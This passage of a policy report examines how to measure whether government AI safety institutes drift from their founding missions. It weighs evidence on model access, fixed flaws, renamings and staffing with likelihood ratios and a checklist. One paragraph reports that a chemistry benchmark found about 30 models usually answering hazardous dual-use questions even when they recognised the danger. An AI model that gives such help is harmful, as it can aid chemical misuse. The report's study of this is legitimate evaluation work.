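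The Korea AI Safety Institute has only a technical role under the Act and does not take part in imposing penalties. Any corrective order would come from the ministry, so the institute's influence would appear in the evidence behind the order. If the ministry began relying on the institute's tests to decide whether a developer had reduced a risk, that would be good evidence that the institute's safety work mattered.

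### Access as a substitute in the UK

The British institute can't order a company to do anything, so the best substitute for an enforcement record is whether companies let it test their models before release and fix what it finds. Two rates would capture this:

access rate = advanced models the institute tested before release ÷ advanced models released

fix rate = flaws the company fixed ÷ flaws the institute reported

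The institute has never published enough to calculate either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's latest annual report, say the institute identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the institute works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities "before they are widely used". Neither source gives the number of vulnerabilities that companies did not fix.

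Companies occasionally give examples of the institute's influence. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had received more than a dozen reports from the institute about weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. A fix is better evidence of influence than access is, because the company has to put engineers to work on it. A fix that delayed a profitable launch would be the most convincing, since companies may fix only the problems that are cheap to fix.

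The UK AI Security Institute's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff had no access to it.

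*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If the institute received none of these models in advance, its access rate for them was zero. Neither company confirmed this.

The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited a Telegraph report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, measured from the first newspaper report of the request to the first report of its reversal. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the request was first reported.

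This episode weakened the institute but is not a sign of mission drift. Its access to models fell because of a decision in Washington, not because its staff or British ministers had chosen to do less testing. A fall in the access rate would point to drift if the institute had stopped asking for models.

The institute can still test models after their release, as it did for its first published results in 2024, but by then people may already be exploiting any flaws it finds.

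### Japan, Singapore and France

In Japan the more useful sign is whether ministries adopt the institute's advice. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but it does not provide for fines. The Cabinet Office used this kind of soft pressure in January 2026, when it asked X to improve its safeguards after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. That request came from the government, not the institute. To credit the institute, an observer would need to find a ministry that had written the institute's evaluation guides into procurement rules or formal guidance, or a company that had changed a product after following them.

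Singapore may be an example of a regulator adopting an institute's advice. The country's institute helped lead an international test of AI agents in July 2025, and six months later the media and technology regulator published a voluntary governance framework for agents. The regulator may well have drawn on the institute's experience, but many governments were working on agents at the time. A citation in the framework, or a named contribution from the institute's staff, would be stronger evidence.

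France's INESIA was founded partly to support regulators, so whether they adopt its advice is close to a direct measure of whether it is carrying out its mission. In September 2025 the French government proposed splitting enforcement of the AI Act among existing regulators, with technical help from ANSSI and PEReN, two of INESIA's four members. Observers could therefore look for French decisions that rely on those members' tests. Those decisions would cover particular uses of AI, because the EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models, including those of the French company Mistral.

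Published advice is a weaker substitute for enforcement actions than access or fixes, because a regulator can welcome a report and then ignore it. The advice becomes good evidence when the regulator changes a rule or a decision and cites it as a reason.

### Is goodwill enough?

The loss of access intensified a debate British politicians had been having since the institute's founding. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that ministers were already planning some changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

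MPs went further in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. They praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. They argued that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that the institute will see models before release, learn about incidents or get a company to act when the two disagree about safety. The MPs identified ten gaps in the British framework. Several correspond to missing steps on the enforcement ladder, including a legal power of access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop a release.

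Campaigners disagree about whether the institute should receive such powers. ControlAI, which campaigns for controls on the most powerful AI, proposed in 2025 making the institute an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards. It argues that nobody can hold companies to their commitments while these remain voluntary. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends independence from ministers but opposes making the institute a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Developers may share more with a tester that can't punish them for what it finds.

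A power of access would have had limited effect in September. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so a British law that applied to models on sale in the UK would not have covered it. A broader law would have forced the company to choose between a British order and a White House request, and it would probably have sided with its own government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction.

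Legal powers would be more useful in ordinary disputes, such as when a company wants to launch a model in Britain before the institute has finished testing it. At present the company can go ahead. If a statute required testing to be finished first, an early launch would break the law, and ministers would have to decide in public whether to enforce it.

Parliament could give that power to another regulator and leave the testing to the institute, much as South Korea separates its ministry from its institute. This would answer part of the Tony Blair Institute's objection, though developers might still hold back if they knew the testers passed everything on. The arrangement would therefore need clear rules about which findings the testers must share.

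Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, suggest reducing the institute's dependence on early access by widening its role. It could help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems, and set requirements for those that test AI in critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that this would take the institute beyond its current remit and require a deliberate political decision. It would also shift the institute modestly toward competitiveness, since part of the aim is to give British firms an advantage. They would not have the institute lead the rollout of AI in public services, because that would spread its technical staff too thinly.

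## How should indicators be combined when they disagree?

The six kinds of evidence often conflict. In Britain, ministers removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit while its research on other societal harms continued. The EU AI Office gained powers that it may have too few people to use. Counting the indicators on each side would give a speech as much weight as a large transfer of staff. A better method weighs each observation by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the mission has changed divided by its probability if the mission has not changed.

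### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3. Each new observation multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 25 per cent chance (an illustrative figure) that a body's mission has changed. Ministers then remove a clause from its remit, but the share of the body's research devoted to the original subject stays steady.

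| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Ministers remove a remit clause | 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The research share stays steady | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |

The ratio of 3 would be right if ministers removed such a clause at 60 per cent of the bodies whose mission had changed and at 20 per cent of those whose mission had not. The ratio of 0.4 would be right if 30 per cent of changed bodies and 75 per cent of unchanged ones kept a steady research share. Together the two observations multiply the odds by only 1.2, so the observer's estimate changes little.

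The ratio for an observation can change with time. Because publications lag behind decisions, almost every body will show a steady research share a few months after a clause disappears. If 90 per cent of changed bodies and 95 per cent of unchanged ones showed a steady share at that point, the ratio would be about 0.95, and the estimated probability of change would fall only from 50 to 49 per cent. Two years later, a steady share would be much better evidence of continuity.

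These ratios are judgements, because nobody has records of hundreds of AI safety bodies from which to calculate them, so an observer should try a range of values. If the ratio for the removed clause is between 2 and 5, the final estimate in the example is between 21 and 40 per cent, so a changed mission remains less likely than not. The starting estimate matters at least as much, since someone who began at 50 per cent would finish at 55 per cent.

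It is also safer to keep separate estimates for narrowing, a shift toward security and a shift toward competitiveness than a single estimate for "drift". The same observation can have a high likelihood ratio for one of these changes and a ratio near 1 for the others.

### Counting the same change twice

Suppose a minister announces in a speech that the clause has been removed, and the department issues a press release about it the same day. An observer who gives each a ratio of 3 will multiply the odds by 9 and reach 75 per cent instead of the correct 50. Even after accounting for the steady research share, this observer would be at 55 per cent instead of 29, and would wrongly conclude that the mission had probably changed.

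Once the speech has happened, the right ratio for the press release is

P(press release | speech, mission changed) ÷ P(press release | speech, mission not changed).

Departments issue press releases about most ministerial announcements, whatever happens afterwards, so this ratio is close to 1. The same goes for ten newspaper articles that quote the speech. Evidence about budgets and staffing can also overlap. If a budget cut forces a body to lose staff, the cut and the lower headcount are largely one event.

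A good precaution is to trace each item back to the decision that produced it and to give items that merely report the same decision a single shared ratio. A later action can still add evidence. Ministers sometimes announce a new team and never staff it, so filling the posts should get its own ratio even though the announcement came first.

### Four rival explanations

An observer can also overstate a ratio by overlooking ways the evidence could arise without a changed mission. Suppose ministers are under pressure to drop an unpopular term from every document they control. They might then remove the clause at 80 per cent of bodies whose mission has changed and 60 per cent of those whose mission has not. The ratio would fall from 3 to 1.3, and the estimate would rise from 25 per cent to only 31 per cent.

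Four such explanations are common, and each predicts something that drift does not.

| Rival explanation | What would favour it over drift |
|---|---|
| The risks changed | Independent researchers turn to the same subject at the same time, and the body keeps its staff on the old subjects |
| The tasks moved elsewhere | Another body has the task, employs people to do it and produces results |
| The body lacks capacity | Work shrinks on all subjects in similar proportions, and new money goes to the original ones |
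| Ministers chose the wording for a political audience | The same words appear across government, while the body's tasks, teams and tests stay the same |

The growth of cyber work at the British institute shows how to check whether the risks changed. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, found that this Chinese model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The British institute had found the same four-month gap on its short cyber tasks. Two bodies under different governments therefore measured much the same risk, although they work together and are not fully independent.

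The United States also provides an example of tasks that moved. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), it directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of AI's cyber capabilities. If the American institute does less cyber work from now on, these agencies may be doing it instead, in which case the institute's work would have narrowed but the government's would not. An order alone does not establish this, since the agencies also have to hire people and run the tests.

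New money is the best test of whether a body has neglected a subject because it was short of staff or because its priorities have changed. A body that was only short of staff should hire for that subject once it has the money, while one with new priorities will spend the money on those. The British institute's extra £120 million and the EU AI Office's planned posts for 2027 will both allow this comparison.

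The American institute's second change of name was mostly a change of wording. The institute, part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the new name need not mean a new mission.

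The task list supports the same conclusion. NIST's web page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks as the Commerce Department's June 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other change is that it refers to "NIST staff" where the announcement named a particular NIST laboratory. The likelihood ratio for this renaming is about 1, so it is little evidence either way about whether the mission has changed.

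### A stricter standard of proof

An estimated 60 or 70 per cent chance that a body has changed its mission is a good reason to look more closely, but a poor basis for publicly accusing it of abandoning that mission. Research on regulatory capture offers a model of stricter proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They compare the usual evidence to learning that a murdered man had quarrelled with his son a few days earlier, which is grounds for suspecting the son but not for convicting him.

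A claim of capture, in their view, has to do three things:

- define the public interest in a way that others could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

One of their examples shows how easily weaker evidence can pass for proof. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view as it aged. His letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted, yet scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. A minister's promise that a safety institute will serve economic growth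 is the same kind of evidence.

Each of the three requirements needs to be adapted for mission drift. The founding purpose, as recorded in the dated baseline, replaces the public interest. This makes the test considerably simpler, because claims of capture depend on a difficult counterfactual about what the public interest required, as Engstrom (2013) points out. Carpenter has suggested a similar shortcut for capture in ProMarket, which is to look for the public interest in the statutes that Congress has passed. Most AI safety bodies have no such statute, so an observer has to use weaker founding texts. Showing that a body left its founding purpose also does not prove that the public is worse off, since the purpose may have been a poor one.

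A safety institute that turned entirely to catching fraudsters would have drifted even if no company benefited. The observer also has to decide how large a shift counts as drift. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes that researchers have no accepted unit for measuring how much bias amounts to capture. Drift has no accepted unit either, so the observer should set a threshold before collecting the data. One possible threshold is a one-third fall, lasting at least two years, in the share of staff working on the founding subjects.

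A threshold also guards against counting evidence that would turn up in any case, a problem the economist Roger Noll identified in studies of regulatory capture. Every regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. Similarly, whenever a body takes on new work, some older subject will make up a smaller share of the total.

A test for mission drift cannot require intent, because a mission can drift without anyone wanting it to. Carpenter and Moss list bureaucratic drift, coincidence and mistakes among the innocent explanations that a claim of capture must exclude, and *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) adds that an industry's interest may coincide with the public's. Requiring intent helps rule out such cases. A test for drift can instead use evidence against each of the four rival explanations.

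This standard will miss some real cases. Carpenter and Moss accept this for regulatory capture because they think overdiagnosis is much more common at present. The tradeoff is less clear for AI safety bodies, because if nobody is testing for a serious risk, the government may find out too late to act. An observer can reasonably raise concerns when a change of mission seems probable, and reserve the word "drift" for cases that meet the stricter standard.

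### When bodies know that outsiders are watching

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In a well-known example from the English health service, ministers set hospitals a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the target.

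An AI safety body could keep "loss of control" on its list of research areas while assigning only one person to it, split a single study into five blog posts, or describe help for exporters as safety evaluation. If most bodies that had changed their mission learned to do this, 70 per cent of changed bodies might show a steady share of research on the original subject, compared with 75 per cent of unchanged bodies. The likelihood ratio would rise from 0.4 to 0.93, so a steady share would look as reassuring as before but provide almost no evidence that the mission was unchanged. The worked example would then end at 48 per cent instead of 29.

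Staff may also word documents in ways that overstate the shift to anyone who reads only the documents. If ministers dislike the word "safety", an institute has good reason to describe the same tests as security work.

The best defence against gaming is to rely on signals that are expensive to fake and on evidence that someone else controls, such as whether a company fixes a flaw. Staffing is expensive to fake because keeping 50 testers on the payroll for show costs nearly as much as having them run tests. Observers can also read a random sample of publications in full each year, without announcing which ones. Publishing a checklist of indicators makes each one a little easier to game, but the effect is smallest for those that are expensive to fake.

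### The American institute as a calibration case

The American institute is useful for checking such judgements because commentators interpreted its first renaming within weeks, and there is now well over a year of later evidence.

Ministerial direction changed first. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The following week, Axios reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was new, and the administration was threatening such employees across the government. Axios left open whether officials objected to the institute's work or had picked the people who were easiest to fire.

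The remit changed almost four months later, on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and gave the institute six tasks. These included testing for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, assessing foreign AI systems, and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* shows that the institute was already testing for such national security risks under its old name, with the defence and energy departments and the NSA, so the tasks concerning foreign competition and regulation were better evidence of a shift.

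Two early readings of these events disagreed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the core mission continuing under a new name. A month later, Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming marked a shift in priority from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

The institute's later work partly supported both MacKenzie and Carvao. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that testing had continued much as before (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The continued testing and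 the new agreements support MacKenzie and count against Carvao's stronger claim that speed would come "above all". But the institute also published several assessments of Chinese models, as its new remit required, which fits Carvao's prediction about competitiveness.

A chemistry test from October 2026 is some evidence that the government still cared about misuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI tried them on about 30 models, which usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025, before the renaming, so the test may reflect the old priorities as much as the new ones.

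Neither early reading predicted what happened to the institute in 2026. In April the White House removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility toward Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The replacement resigned within months. In June, officials told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. By November the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and a White House office had asked the institute's officials to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

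The institute has published since the reported pause, so "stopped publishing" is too strong. NIST (2026) released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed later that month. By early December, NIST was asking for comments on the institute's draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and had announced practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. Both July assessments covered Chinese models. If the institute keeps publishing results only for foreign models, the case that it has shifted toward competitiveness will be stronger, although it may still be testing American models in private.

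The American institute also has little funding. The Associated Press put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer put it at about $15 million, roughly a sixth. The figures differ because only Transformer counted a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in published safety documents for some of their 2026 models, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American one with none.

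The evidence suggests that the institute became weaker and less independent but kept testing, with more attention to foreign competition. Some critics told the Associated Press that it might soften its findings to please the technology industry. That would be capture, but the evidence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. White House officials ordered the pause and removed the director, while OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

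An observer who raised their estimate from 25 to 50 per cent after the new remit of June 2025 would have done reasonably well. One who treated Vance's speech, the threatened firings, Lutnick's statement and the new name as four independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have reached 96 per cent. But much of that evidence came from a single change in the White House's attitude, which had partly reversed within 15 months.

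### A checklist

| What to record | How often | What should move the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Remit texts, with saved copies | Every three months | Ministers remove a task and nobody else takes it over |
| Ministers' instructions | As they appear | The body acts on an instruction and had no earlier plan to do so |
| Budgets, from plans to actual spending | Every year | Money moves between subjects |
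| Job adverts, filled posts and departures | Every month | A subject's share of staff changes and stays changed |
| Evaluations and research, coded by content | Every six months | The balance of subjects changes more than a year after the suspected shift |
| Enforcement, or access, fixes and adopted advice | Every month | A regulator escalates a case, or drops one without a legal reason |

Each entry should include the date, the decision behind it, a likelihood ratio and the most plausible rival explanation. The estimate needs recalculating only twice a year and after any large transfer of staff or money.

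Observers should write down in advance what would change their minds. Someone who thinks a mission has not changed should consider drift the more likely explanation after seeing evidence from two separate decisions, provided that at least one required giving something up and the rival explanations fit badly. A new name, a speech or one resignation should not be enough. Someone who believes that a body has drifted should become much less confident if it receives new money and spends most of it on the subjects it was founded to study.
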